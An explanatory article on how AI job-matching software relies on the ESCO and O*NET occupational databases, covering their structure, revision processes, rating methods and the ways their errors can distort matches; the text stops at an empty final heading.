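# How AI job matching uses the ESCO and O*NET occupational databases, and how their errors spread

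## What occupational taxonomies are and where job matching uses them

An occupational taxonomy is an organised list of occupations, each with a code, a name and a description, and often with links to the skills the work requires. Two public taxonomies used in job-matching software are ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), which the European Commission runs, and O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), which the US Department of Labor funds. Job sites, employment services and recruitment companies use them to convert the text of CVs and vacancies into standard codes, which computers can compare far more easily than people's own descriptions of their work.

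Employers choose their own job titles, so the same work goes by many names. The Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Occupation Group 2423.3 Human Resources Officer* reproduces an older version of an ESCO entry that lists 31 alternative names, including "personnel administrator", "HR rep" and "lifelong learning coach". One title can also cover quite different work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives "painter" as an example in its *2018 SOC System*. A painter may make pictures, paint houses or run a machine that sprays coatings in a factory, and the American classification has a separate code for each. A program that compared only the words would miss a personnel administrator who fits an HR vacancy, and would match a portrait artist with a factory spraying job.

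### Occupations, codes, labels and skill links

Occupational taxonomies list occupations, which are broader than jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, defines a job in its *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. In an example from the European Commission's *ESCO handbook* (2017), flying a Boeing 747 between Paris and New York is a job, while "airline transport pilot" is an occupation. Assigning a job an occupation code therefore always loses some detail, even when the code is right.

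The code shows the occupation's place in a hierarchy. ESCO takes its top four levels from the ILO's classification, ISCO-08, in which each added digit narrows the group. Code 2 covers professionals, 24 covers business and administration professionals, 242 covers administration professionals, and 2423 covers personnel and careers professionals. ISCO-08 stops at the fourth digit, where it has 436 groups according to the TSO Shop's listing for *International standard classification of occupations 2008*. ESCO adds its own occupations below that level, such as human resources officer (2423.3).

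According to the European Commission's *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)*, every ESCO occupation belongs to exactly one four-digit group, so an occupation that straddles two groups must be assigned to one of them. Human resource managers have their own ISCO-08 group, 1212, under "Managers", while human resources officers belong to 2423, which differs at the first digit. Yet the Open Risk Manual's copy of ESCO lists "human resources manager" as an alternative name for human resources officer. Software could therefore place a CV with that title on either branch, depending on which list it consults.

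In ESCO, each occupation is a concept, and labels are the names for it. For example, "baker", "boulanger" and "Bäcker/in" are the English, French and German labels for the concept of someone who bakes and sells bread. Each concept has one preferred label per language, which no other occupation in that language may reuse, and any number of alternative labels for the other words people use. A program that looks up a job title searches these labels, so it finds nothing if nobody has added the title, even if the work is ordinary.

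Finally, ESCO links each occupation to essential skills, which usually matter regardless of employer or country, and to optional skills, which depend on the particular workplace. For a waiter, serving beverages is essential and preparing flambéed dishes is optional, though a French restaurant that serves crêpes Suzette may require it. O*NET instead rates every occupation on the same long list of characteristics, called descriptors.

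### Where the two databases came from

O*NET grew out of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a book the US Department of Labor produced to help public employment offices match jobseekers with jobs. The research for it began after Congress set up the US Employment Service in 1933, and the first edition, published in 1939, defined about 17,500 jobs, according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). When the Council reviewed a later edition in 1980, it found that nearly two-thirds of the descriptions were based on observing fewer than two jobs and that manufacturing was overrepresented. The Department eventually replaced the book with O*NET, releasing the first database in October 1998. The European Commission published the first full version of ESCO on 28 July 2017 and major updates in January 2022 and May 2024, according to its *ESCO Member States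 Working Group Terms of Reference* (2025). ESCO was intended partly for automated matching on EURES, the European network through which public employment services exchange vacancies and CVs, and EU rules now provide for that use.

O*NET is also built on a statistical classification, the US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal agencies use to sort workers when they collect and publish data. The SOC has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification*. O*NET splits some of these further, so its own list, O*NET-SOC, has 1,016 occupations. O*NET publishes detailed data for 923 of them. The nearest American counterpart to ESCO's human resources officer is Human Resources Specialists, which O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists under the code 13-1071.00.

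The two underlying classifications group jobs differently. ISCO-08 sorts them by both skill level and field, whereas the SOC distinguishes detailed occupations by the work people do, regardless of their education or certificates. Comparing a European code with an American one therefore requires a conversion table, and some entries will have no exact equivalent.

ISCO-08 and the SOC exist mainly to produce statistics, not to decide whether one person suits one vacancy. Suppose a statistical office puts a few human resources officers in the wrong group and wrongly counts a few other workers as human resources officers. These errors can cancel out in the national total, but not for an officer whose CV has the wrong code.

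It is hard to say how much matching software relies on these databases. O*NET's web services, which let other organisations' programs use its data and search tools, had more than 6,700 users in March 2026, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). That count includes other uses, such as career guidance, so it overstates the number of matching systems using the service. It also omits everyone who downloads the database instead.

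### The five steps from a CV to a ranked list

A CV might read "people partner, five years, onboarding and payroll", and a vacancy might be for a human resources officer. A recruiter who knew that some companies now call their human resources staff "people partners" would see the fit at once, but software has to identify it in stages.

1. Read the text. The program splits the CV into parts it can handle: a job title ("people partner"), a length of time (five years) and some duties (onboarding and payroll). It does the same for the vacancy, where the duties are more likely to come as paragraphs of prose.

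2. Code the occupation. The program assigns each title to a taxonomy entry. The vacancy is easy, since its title is ESCO's preferred label for 2423.3. "People partner" is not among the 31 alternative names in the Open Risk Manual's copy, so with that list a plain lookup fails and the program has to work from the meaning of the words.

3. Extract the skills. "Payroll" corresponds to "manage payroll", one of the 18 essential skills in the same copy. (The newer description that World Of Taxonomy's *human resources officer* takes from ESCO version 1.2.1 still includes payroll work.) "Onboarding" is awkward, because no skill in the entry has that name. "Recruit employees" and "train employees" are both plausible, and the choice has consequences, since the entry has recruiting as essential and training as optional.

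4. Convert codes where the systems differ. If both documents carry ESCO codes, there is nothing to do. If an American system has already coded the vacancy as 13-1071.00, the program needs a crosswalk, which is a table linking the entries of one classification to those of another.

5. Score and rank. The program compares the codes and skills on each side, perhaps along with years of experience and location, and sorts the candidates for the employer or the vacancies for the jobseeker.

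A program may also add skills that the applicant never wrote down. The European Commission's *Competence-based job matching* presents this as one of ESCO's benefits, because the database holds a typical skill set for each occupation, which lets software translate work experience into skills. Once the program has coded the people partner as a human resources officer, it can add employment law and interviewing, which are essential skills for that occupation. These inferred skills appeal mostly because they help people who write short CVs. They also make the occupation code more important than it seems, because a wrong code adds a whole set of wrong skills and leaves out the right ones.

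Real products differ from this outline. Some do not need to convert codes, and others code occupations and extract skills separately, so a mistake in one does not affect the other. Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Enhancing Job Matching* and did not use ESCO's links between occupations and skills.

### Comparing meanings, and counting how often the software is right

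"People partner" is one example of a general problem. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026) points out that job adverts are full of informal phrasing, abbreviations and company-specific terms that differ from the wording in the taxonomies. Older programs searched for dictionary terms and failed when an employer paraphrased them. Most newer ones use embeddings.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A model learns to produce these lists from large amounts of writing. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but in this invented example a model uses two, giving "people partner" the numbers (4, 3), "human resources officer" (3, 4) and "dance partner" (0, 5). The lists are usually compared by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. It is the sum of the products of the paired numbers,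 divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three lists here. "People partner" and "human resources officer" score (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5), or 0.96, while "people partner" and "dance partner" score (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5), or 0.60. The program therefore matches "people partner" to "human resources officer", even though "people partner" shares a word with "dance partner".

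The same comparison works for skills. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes a system for US job postings in which a classifier first discards sentences that do not describe a skill. The system then compares each remaining sentence with example statements for every ESCO skill to find the closest match. The American researchers chose the European list for this step because they found it more detailed than O*NET's skills and those of two international organisations.

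The weakness of the method is that when the taxonomy has no suitable entry, the program still returns the nearest one as a match, unless its designers have set a minimum similarity.

Researchers often measure how well a system matches text to taxonomy entries by top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which its first suggestion is the correct entry. If a program assigns occupations to ten CVs and its first suggestion is right for seven, its top-1 accuracy is 70%, even if its second suggestion is right for the other three.

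Saroglou and colleagues tested their system on 542 vacancies from Ethiopia, which trained staff had labelled with ESCO occupations. The best version compared only job titles, after extra training on pairs of titles and ESCO labels, and its first choice was correct for 292 vacancies (53.9%). The best version that used the full advert text reached 49.8%. The top result is far better than guessing among 3,007 occupations, but if the system sent vacancies straight to jobseekers, nearly half would go out under the wrong occupation. It could do a good deal better if it showed a person its five best suggestions. It is uncertain how far the results apply to CVs or to vacancies in Europe.

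Top-1 accuracy also scores every wrong answer the same. Suppose one program classifies the people partner under training and staff development professionals, ISCO-08 group 2424, next to the correct group. Another classifies them under dancers and choreographers, group 2653. Both score zero for that CV, but the first program might still show it to an employer with a human resources vacancy.

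## What ESCO contains and how it is made

ESCO consists of two connected lists, one of occupations and one of skills. The European Commission's portal currently lists 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages: the 24 official languages of the EU plus Icelandic, Norwegian, Ukrainian and Arabic. Some sources still use older totals, such as the 13,485 skills that the Commission gives for 2019.

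### One occupation record

The Open Risk Manual's older copy of the human resources officer record shows which fields a matching program can use, though the labels and skills may have changed since.

An occupation's ESCO record has a code, labels and a web address that identifies the occupation in every language. The record can also hold hidden terms, such as outdated names and misspellings, which a search can use but readers do not see. The European Commission's *Occupations* lists descriptions, scope notes and information on regulation among the record's other fields.

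The officer's alternative labels range from "HR assistant" to "HR director" and include "skills trainer". An HR director seems closer to ESCO's separate occupation of human resources manager, which the Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Occupation Group 1212.1 Human Resources Manager* describes as planning and designing a company's staffing processes.

Skills take up most of the record. 123test's *Profession human resources officer* reproduces the same entry and defines each of its 18 essential items, of which 15 are skills and three are areas of knowledge (employment law, labour legislation and job market offers). Another 21 items are optional. In the description, human resources officers negotiate with employment agencies and arrange training, yet "negotiate with employment agencies" and "organise training" are both optional items. A program would therefore treat these duties as central to the job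 if it compared descriptions, but as extras if it used the skill links.

ESCO also has no proficiency levels to show how well a worker needs to do something. The European Commission's *Towards ESCO version 1.2* (2022) lists this among the classification's problems. Someone who ran payroll for 4,000 employees and someone who typed in overtime hours for a small shop could therefore end up with the same entry, "manage payroll".

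ESCO links each occupation to the same essential and optional skills in every language version, as the European Commission confirmed to national officials at its *Member States Working Group plenary meeting* (2025). This lets users compare a Finnish CV with a Portuguese vacancy, but it cannot show differences in what employers in the two countries expect of the same occupation.

### Skills, knowledge and the hierarchy that holds them

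According to the European Commission's *Skills*, every entry in ESCO's skills list is either a knowledge concept or a skill/competence concept, and ESCO does not distinguish skills from competences. A knowledge concept names a body of facts or theory, usually with a noun, as in "employment law". A skill/competence concept names an action, as in "recruit employees". Each entry also has a reusability level, which indicates how widely it applies, and a list of the occupations for which it is essential or optional.

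The Commission began building a hierarchy for these entries in 2019, two years after the first full release, partly to help match jobseekers with vacancies. The hierarchy has four branches: knowledge, language skills and knowledge, skills, and transversal skills, which are useful in almost any job. Much of its structure comes from North American sources. The developers placed O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", mid-level descriptions of what people do at work, at the second level, then built most of the third level from the same activities, singly or in clusters. Some of the upper groups came from a Canadian glossary.

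As a result, ESCO groups many skills by the kind of activity they involve, even if the jobs that use them have little in common. One group, for gathering information from physical or electronic sources, contains "undertake employee screening", "collect cyber defence data" and "collect client fitness information". A program that treats skills close together in the hierarchy as similar would find some similarity between a recruiter, a security analyst and a fitness instructor.

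### How new entries get in

The European Commission's *ESCO V1.2 Factsheet* (2023) describes preparing version 1.2 as a two-year process. The December 2022 note explains how the Commission searched for missing occupations and skills.

One search for missing occupations started from national classifications. Many countries have tables that match their own occupations to ESCO's, and a similar table exists for O*NET. Where a national occupation had no exact match, a language model suggested the most similar ESCO entries. If the similarity was above a set threshold, the Commission treated the occupation as already covered. Otherwise, staff checked how often the job title appeared in EURES vacancies, and titles that were common enough became candidates for new entries.

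Another search started from EURES vacancies and profiles on Europass, the EU's online CV service. Software grouped similar vacancies or profiles into clusters and recorded how common and how widespread each cluster was. A multilingual model then compared the clusters with ESCO's occupations, so that staff could set aside those ESCO already covered. According to a European Commission article on the method, frequent job titles with no counterpart in ESCO are good candidates for investigation. The same comparison can suggest alternative labels for existing occupations.

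The Commission also took suggestions from industry associations, unions, employers and charities. Experts then checked the candidate terms and helped to draft the entries. Their checks can remove most of what the software finds. In one exercise, a model compared about 144 green skills that the European Training Foundation had identified in online adverts with the skills already in ESCO. After manual review, the Commission added eight terms as alternative labels and drafted five new concepts. The totals don't show whether ESCO already covered most of the others or the reviewers accepted loose matches.

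These searches favour work that employers advertise often and in many places. An official at the March 2025 meeting said that adverts may also leave out skills that a job needs, or describe them in non-standard terms. The Commission replied that most of its adverts come from public employment services and EURES countries, that it also uses Europass profiles and courses from national databases, and that it trusts these sources because of their origin. Their origin is a good reason to believe that the vacancies are real, but it is a weak answer to the objection, because a genuine advert can still omit what every applicant is expected to know.

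Once the English drafts are ready, the Commission consults the member states. For version 1.2, it received 740 comments from 11 member states and Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, according to the European Commission's *ESCO v.1.2. major version* (2024). It accepted 518 in full and 135 in part. The other 16 member states sent no comments, although their employment services are meant to use ESCO.

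The Commission used vacancy data to settle some of the disputes. One commenter wanted to add "reporting on observations" to the record for fisheries observers, who monitor fishing on behalf of authorities. The Commission found no sign of that skill in the vacancies and did not add it, although reporting is a large part of an observer's job. Another skill in the record may cover it. The same review improved the entry by adding fish identification as essential knowledge and removing "extinguish fires".

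ESCO also listed "find grants" as an essential skill for recycling specialists. One commenter pointed out that it is not essential in Sweden, and another suggested making it optional. The Commission instead removed the link between the skill and the occupation for all countries.

Commission translators then translate the preferred labels and descriptions into each language. The alternative labels generally come from online vacancies and occasionally include typing errors from them. For the concepts new in version 1.2, the Commission asked each country to confirm at least one alternative label per concept and to choose words that employers there use over literal translations. Some countries replied that they lacked the staff for so much checking and that some of the original translations were poor. Version 1.2 also corrected 356 occupation names and 486 occupation descriptions across eight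 languages.

The number of alternative labels also varies by language, so a title lookup is more likely to succeed in some languages than in others. When countries that share a language disagree about an alternative label, the Commission uses the less populous country's variant. For example, if Belgium and the Netherlands disagreed about a Dutch job title, the Commission would use Belgium's.

### What a new version can change

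The European Commission divides ESCO releases into major and minor versions. A major version can add concepts and change their meaning or the structure of the data. A minor version can correct labels, translations, typing errors and the links between concepts, but it does not add or remove concepts.

| Version | Released | Type | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2017 | First full version | About 13,500 skills |
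| 1.1 | January 2022 | Major | 515 new concepts |
| 1.1.1 | September 2022 | Minor | Better translations and a list of digital skills |
| 1.1.2 | February 2024 | Minor | Quality fixes |
| 1.2 | May 2024 | Major | 35 occupations, 42 skills and 196 knowledge concepts added |
| 1.2.1 | December 2025 | Minor | Revised translations, labels and skill links |

The difference determines how long an error lasts. The Commission could add "people partner" as another name for human resources officer in a minor version, but it can add a missing occupation or remove a duplicate skill only in a major one. The last major version came out in May 2024, so any duplicate skill it contained is still there in December 2026.

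ESCO releases have also run late. The Commission planned to publish version 1.2 in November 2023 and to correct its translations in a minor version in the second quarter of 2024. Version 1.2 came out six months late, and the corrections came out in version 1.2.1, about a year and a half later than planned.

Matching services then have to adopt the release. In March 2023, 14 months after version 1.1 came out, EURES was still using version 1.0 (European Commission, 2023). The Commission publishes "delta files" that list every change since the previous version. Developers can use them to find the stored CVs and vacancies that a new release affects.

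### The defects the Commission has counted

In the December 2022 note, the Commission defined two skills as duplicates if they described the same activity in the same or a very similar working context. Staff had identified 446 suspected duplicates by hand. For each, they used a model to find ten similar entries and checked how often people used each entry in Europass and EURES. They could then delete an exact duplicate or merge two complementary entries, carrying over the labels and links to occupations. The Commission expected to retire 159 skills, a little over a third of the suspected duplicates.

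The note also reports that 64 occupations had fewer than five essential skills, four had more than 70 essential skills, and 69 had more than 70 optional skills. Human resources officer, with 18 essential and 21 optional skills, is far from either extreme.

Both kinds of imbalance can distort a match. If a program counts the skills a CV shares with each occupation, an occupation with 90 skills has many more chances to share a few than one with 15, even if the applicant has never done similar work. An occupation with only four essential skills gives the program little evidence, and an applicant who lacks one of them is missing a quarter of the requirements. The Commission gave inaccurate matching results as a reason for the review.

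The counts cover at most 137 of roughly 3,000 occupations, or less than 5%. They probably understate the problem, because an occupation with 65 optional skills is not counted. In 2025, officials asked the Commission why it had chosen 70 as the limit, and it answered that 70 was a very high starting point that it could revise later.

A count of skills also cannot show whether they are the right ones, and a test for another purpose found that some were not. Public employment services were working on a common way to measure how "green" an occupation is, and the Commission tried one on ESCO by calculating the share of each occupation's skills that had a green label. Some occupations came out greener than expected and others less green. Giving essential skills more weight than optional ones did not improve the result enough, so the Commission proposed revising the links between occupations and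 skills, which matching software also uses.

The European Commission's *ESCO v1.2* reports 18 quality tasks and updates to more than 12,000 concepts for that version, about 70% of everything in ESCO. Many of those changes must have been small, since the tasks included moving skills within the hierarchy and removing duplicate terms. The summary has no figure for how many of the 159 skills the Commission retired. The occupations with too many skills evidently needed more work, because they were on the task list again for version 1.2.1.

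The European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1* reports that the release revised the links of occupations with too many skills and updated the links to green skills. It mentions no similar repair for occupations with too few skills, so some of the 64 may still have too few. The Commission also removed repetitions between preferred and alternative labels in all 28 languages. The name "find grants", for example, had appeared twice within a single concept. It is unclear whether the clean-up also covered names shared by two occupations, such as "human resources manager".

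### Skills that overlap without being duplicates

The UK government endorsed ESCO as a data standard, although it wanted a list of skills without overlaps. Its page *European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations*, written when version 1.1 was current, explains that some ESCO skills are not distinct enough, which makes it much harder to compare jobs or identify the skills a person could take from one job to another.

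The human resources officer record lists several overlapping skills. The definition of "recruit employees" includes interviewing, but "interview people" is also a separate essential skill. "Employment law" covers employees' rights under their contracts, while "labour legislation" covers the laws that govern working conditions. An applicant who writes only "employment law" on a CV may get credit for just one of these two, though few recruiters would see a gap.

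Removing duplicates would not solve this, because the entries differ slightly. The Commission also considers the variety useful because employers and educators both need to find their own terms in the list. It accepts that some users prefer a smaller set. Portugal's public employment service, for example, picks the 20 most relevant skills for each occupation.

A long list of skills helps a program recognise the many ways adverts describe the same work, but a short one makes it easier to compare a person with a job. The Commission could ease this trade-off by merging overlapping skills and keeping their names as alternative labels for the merged entry. A program could then still recognise the different phrasings, and would lose only the finer distinctions.

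The UK has since developed its own classification. The *UK Standard Skills Classification Development Report* describes 3,350 occupational skills, about a quarter of ESCO's total, although ESCO's total includes knowledge concepts, which the UK classification lists separately.

### Regrouping skills by sector and by shared adverts

The European Commission's *ESCO note on updates to the skills pillar* (2025) proposes an alternative skills hierarchy with 19 top-level groups, mostly sectors of the economy, and up to seven levels. Employee screening would move to human resources, cyber defence data to cyber security, and client fitness information to sports.

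Sorting skills by sector also causes problems, because many skills belong to more than one sector. "Measure pollution" would go under support activities for construction, although environmental inspectors also use this skill. Manufacturing and retail together would hold 26% of all skills.

The Commission therefore added a separate measure of which skills employers ask for together. It used 20 million online job adverts in several languages, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had collected. For two skills A and B, the score is:

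co-occurrence (A, B) = number of adverts with both A and B ÷ number of adverts with A

The score runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 means that 30% of the adverts that ask for skill A also ask for skill B. Swapping the two skills usually changes the score. The Commission's examples include natural language processing (the use of computers to handle human language) as skill A and machine learning as skill B, with a score between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose that 1,000 adverts ask for natural language processing and 300 of these also ask for machine learning. The score is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. If 20,000 adverts ask for machine learning, the score in the other direction is 300 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015. A program could reasonably suggest machine learning to someone who lists natural language processing, but would have much less reason to do the reverse.

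The Commission left out languages and transversal skills, which reduced the list to 13,454 concepts, and kept the 59,846 pairs that scored at least 0.2. About 79% of the skills appeared in at least one of these pairs. In 28% of the pairs, the two skills belonged to different top-level groups of the alternative hierarchy. One such pair is "chemistry" and "mix chemicals", which a program using only the hierarchy would treat as unrelated.

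High scores do not always mean that two skills are related. "Bookkeeping regulations" co-occurs with "office software", though the Commission acknowledges that they have no direct connection in meaning. The formula makes such results likely because it does not adjust for how common skill B is. If a quarter of all adverts mentioned office software, an unrelated skill would still score about 0.25 with it and pass the cut-off. Dividing the score by the share of all adverts that mention B would correct for this.

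In 2025 the Commission consulted twelve organisations, including the Swedish employment service and the labour-market data company Lightcast, on both the hierarchy and the scores. It asked whether the structures would be useful in their work, but did not ask them to check where individual skills were placed or whether particular pairs made sense.

### The plan for an ontology and version 2.0

The co-occurrence scores show that two skills appear together, but not why. To address this, the Commission plans in the long term to turn ESCO into an ontology, a formal description of concepts and the different kinds of relation between them. At present, a skill can belong to a broader group and be essential or optional for an occupation. An ontology could also record that chemistry is knowledge relevant to mixing chemicals, or that environmental legislation regulates urban planning.

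The Commission wants to build it in layers. The most general layer would define ideas that apply in any field, such as object and process. The basic categories of ESCO, such as skill and occupation, would come below it, followed by the detailed concepts of the European labour market. An application layer would hold arrangements for particular uses, including the sector-based groups, so the Commission could change the groups used for browsing or matching without altering the concepts underneath.

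The main benefit for matching is that a program could use the reason for a link. It could accept a chemistry course as partial evidence for a job mixing chemicals, and ignore a link between bookkeeping and office software that exists only because they happen to appear together. But this would take a lot of work. Someone has to decide which relations are true for almost 14,000 skills, and the Commission has struggled to keep the simpler essential and optional links in order.

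The plan has moved slowly through the working group of member states. The papers for the *25th ESCO MSWG focus meeting* (European Commission, 2024) include a note on new principles for the taxonomy. The papers for the group's March 2026 meeting include a note on "ESCO Major Version v2.0" (European Commission, 2026), and in June the Commission listed papers on restructuring the skills list (European Commission, 2026). The Commission has extended the group's mandate to 2030, and its list of versions still ends at 1.2.1, with no date for 2.0. If the restructuring retires or splits existing skills, every service that stores CVs coded with the current version will have to convert them.

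## What O*NET contains and how its ratings are made

ESCO labels each skill as essential or optional for an occupation, but O*NET's ratings are numbers, so a program can tell that negotiation matters a great deal in one occupation and very little in another. O*NET's descriptors have to be general to fit every kind of work. For example, O*NET rates human resources specialists on negotiation and reading comprehension, but it has no skill as specific as ESCO's "manage payroll".

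The latest O*NET release, version 31.0, came out in August 2026. It has detailed data on 923 occupations and little more than a code, a title and a description for another 93. O*NET has survey answers from workers or occupation experts for 912 of the 923. Legislators are an exception because O*NET has decided not to survey them, according to its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*.

### The main groups of descriptors

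In May 2026 O*NET reorganised its data under three headings: Worker, Job and Market. Broadly, Worker covers what people bring to the work, such as skills and knowledge, and Job covers their duties and working conditions. Market covers things like pay and job openings, which O*NET gets largely from other government sources. The Worker and Job data are the most useful for matching software.

| Group | Descriptors | Who rates them |
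|---|---|---|
| Essential skills, such as writing | 10 | Analysts |
| Transferable skills, such as negotiation | 25 | Analysts |
| Abilities, such as oral comprehension | 52 | Analysts |
| Knowledge, such as law and government | 33 | Workers or occupation experts |
| General work activities, such as getting information | 41 | Workers or occupation experts |
| Work context, the conditions of the job | 57 | Workers or occupation experts |
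| Work styles, such as dependability | 21 | AI and experts together |

In O*NET, "essential skills" are ten general skills that analysts rate for every occupation, including occupations where the skills hardly matter. O*NET called them "basic skills" until the May 2026 reorganisation. ESCO uses the term "essential skills" differently, so a developer who combines the two databases could easily mistake O*NET's list for a list of requirements.

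O*NET also has lists without ratings. Version 30.3 contained 57,543 job titles and 31,821 links between occupations and software products, according to O*NET. The software list is the most specific part of the database, and it lets a program match a CV and a vacancy that name the same product.

### How tasks lead up to general activities

A task is a statement of one duty. Version 31.0 has 18,838 tasks, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, or about 20 for each occupation with data. Each task belongs to a single occupation, so a program that looked for identical tasks would find no overlap between payroll clerks and human resources specialists, even if their work were similar.

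O*NET deals with this by linking tasks to detailed work activities (DWAs), which are worded so that several occupations can share them. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 24,087 of these links. *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, also from O*NET, places each detailed activity under exactly one broader intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under exactly one general activity. The 18,838 linked tasks lead to 2,087 detailed activities, which are grouped into 332 intermediate activities (the same 332 that ESCO's developers borrowed) and then into 41 general ones.

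To take an invented example, a human resources specialist's task "interview applicants about their work history" might link to a detailed activity of interviewing people to collect information. That could belong to an intermediate activity about obtaining information from others, and then to the general activity "Getting Information". Journalists and detectives would probably share the intermediate activity. Every occupation shares the general activity, since O*NET rates all occupations on all 41 general activities, and they differ only in the size of the rating. The detailed and intermediate activities have no ratings of their own. A program can use them to identify which activities an occupation involves, but it needs the tasks to determine how much each activity matters.

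Workers also decide which tasks stay on the list. They mark whether each task is relevant to their job and rate how important it is. O*NET classes a task as core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Other tasks are supplemental. Until 2024 O*NET kept any task that at least 10% of respondents found relevant. Version 29.0 raised the minimum to 25%, and the change affected 466 tasks in 228 occupations that had no new survey data, according to O*NET's *Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The lists are easier to read as a result, but a duty that one worker in five performs no longer qualifies, so the record describes the job less well for people who specialise in that duty.

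### Who supplies the ratings

RTI International, a research contractor, runs the surveys. It samples workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million, then asks a contact person at each one which of up to ten occupations the workplace employs. The contact person lists the staff in those occupations, and RTI randomly picks up to eight people per occupation and 20 per workplace.

Each of those workers gets a list of tasks for the occupation and one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or work context, so no single worker describes the whole job. The contact person hands out the questionnaires, and RTI does not speak to the workers, who stay anonymous.

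RTI now looks for workers mainly in the industries where their occupation is common, as long as these cover at least half of the occupation's workers. It once asked hospitals about bricklayers, because employment statistics showed that a few worked there, and lost credibility with the people it called. RTI tested the rule on 18 randomly chosen occupations by comparing samples that covered at least 80% of workers with samples cut to 50%. According to O*NET, it found no systematic difference in the ratings. The test supports the averages, but the rating for bricklayers still doesn't include responses from those who work in hospitals.

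Some occupations are too small, too new or too scattered for this method, so O*NET surveys occupation experts instead. An expert must have at least five years' experience of the occupation as a worker, trainer or supervisor, at least one year doing the work, and some contact with it in the past six months. Professional associations usually supply the names, and each expert fills in all three questionnaires. Historically, O*NET used experts for about 25% of occupations. O*NET (2024) expected that share to reach 40% by February 2027 because fewer employers and workers were answering the ordinary survey. The experts' answers may lean towards how established members of a profession do the job, which would make the ratings a poorer guide to what a newcomer needs.

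O*NET considers skills and abilities too abstract for a questionnaire, so trained analysts rate them using information that workers have supplied. For skills, a 2006 study found no clear evidence that either workers or analysts gave more accurate ratings, so O*NET chose analysts on practical grounds such as cost. Most matching programs that use O*NET's "skills" are therefore using the judgement of analysts who have read about the job.

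### Importance, level and the 0–100 scale

Most descriptors have two ratings. Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Level runs from 0 to 7 and measures how much of the skill or knowledge the work requires. Speaking may be equally important to a receptionist and a trial lawyer, but the lawyer needs it at a higher level.

Because the scales have different lengths and starting points, O*NET OnLine converts both to a scale from 0 to 100:

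standardised score = (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 100

An importance rating of 4 becomes (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) × 100, or 75. A level of 3.5 becomes (3.5 − 0) ÷ (7 − 0) × 100, or 50.

The downloadable files contain the original ratings, so developers have to convert them to a 0–100 scale themselves, which is easy to get wrong. If they divide importance by 5 without first subtracting the minimum, a 4 becomes 80 instead of 75, and a 1 becomes 20 instead of 0. Every occupation then gets 20 points for each skill that does not matter to it, which makes unrelated occupations look more alike. The files also list each descriptor twice, with one row for importance and one for level. A program that ignores the scale column will treat them as two ratings of the same thing.

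In sample records from O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), eight analysts rated reading comprehension for farm equipment mechanics. They gave it an average importance of 3.00 and an average level of 2.88, which convert to 50 and 41. The standard error, which measures how far an average might be off because only some people gave ratings, is zero for importance because all eight analysts chose 3. They had read much the same material, so their agreement does not show that mechanics would agree with them.

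### How precise the ratings are

O*NET aims for 20 completed questionnaires of each type per occupation and accepts as few as 15. With samples of 15 to 25, half of the importance-type scales had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.6 points or less, and half of the level scales had one of plus or minus 0.9 or less. Converted to the 0–100 scale, these margins are 15 points for importance and about 13 for level. The least precise 5% of the scales had intervals wider than about 26 to 28 converted points either way.

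If one occupation scores 60 on a descriptor and another scores 70, the difference may therefore be due to chance. O*NET says its samples are adequate for general users who want information about occupations, and they probably are adequate for career guidance. A matching program that ranks hundreds of candidates by small differences in score needs more precise data. Errors partly cancel out when the program adds up many descriptors, so they are most likely to distort the ranking when it relies on a few.

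One column in the database files flags ratings with low precision, which O*NET recommends suppressing, and another flags descriptors that are not relevant to an occupation. A program that reads only the rating ignores both flags.

Fewer people now answer the surveys. O*NET's *Summary of Response Rate Experience to Date* (2023) gives these figures:

| Group | June 2001 to December 2022 | 2020–2022 |
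|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 68% | 39% |
| Workers at participating workplaces | 63% | 48% |
| Occupation experts | 69% | 58–59% |

Both the workplace and the worker have to agree, so the combined response rate is the product of their two rates. It was recently about 19%, compared with 43% over the whole period. O*NET points out that response rates have also fallen in other voluntary surveys. Two run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics had rates of 31% and 48% in March 2023. But those declines do not make O*NET's respondents more typical of their occupations. O*NET gives extra weight to groups that respond less, which corrects for known differences such as industry or workplace size, but not for others, such as overworked staff being less likely to fill in a questionnaire about their workload.

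The other main weakness is that each rating is an average, which a larger sample would not fix. O*NET designed its ratings to distinguish occupations from one another, and accepts that they may miss differences between jobs in different industries. In an example from the *Data Dictionary*, 28 medical laboratory technologists rated the importance of knowing law and government at an average of 2.52, or 38 on the 0–100 scale, with a confidence interval of 23 to 53. Multiplying the standard error (0.288) by the square root of 28 gives a rough standard deviation for individual answers of about 1.5 points, on a scale that spans only four. Survey weighting probably inflates that figure somewhat, but some technologists must still have called this knowledge very important while others saw little use for it. A program that reads only the score of 38 treats this knowledge as somewhat important for all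 of them.

### What comes from job adverts and AI

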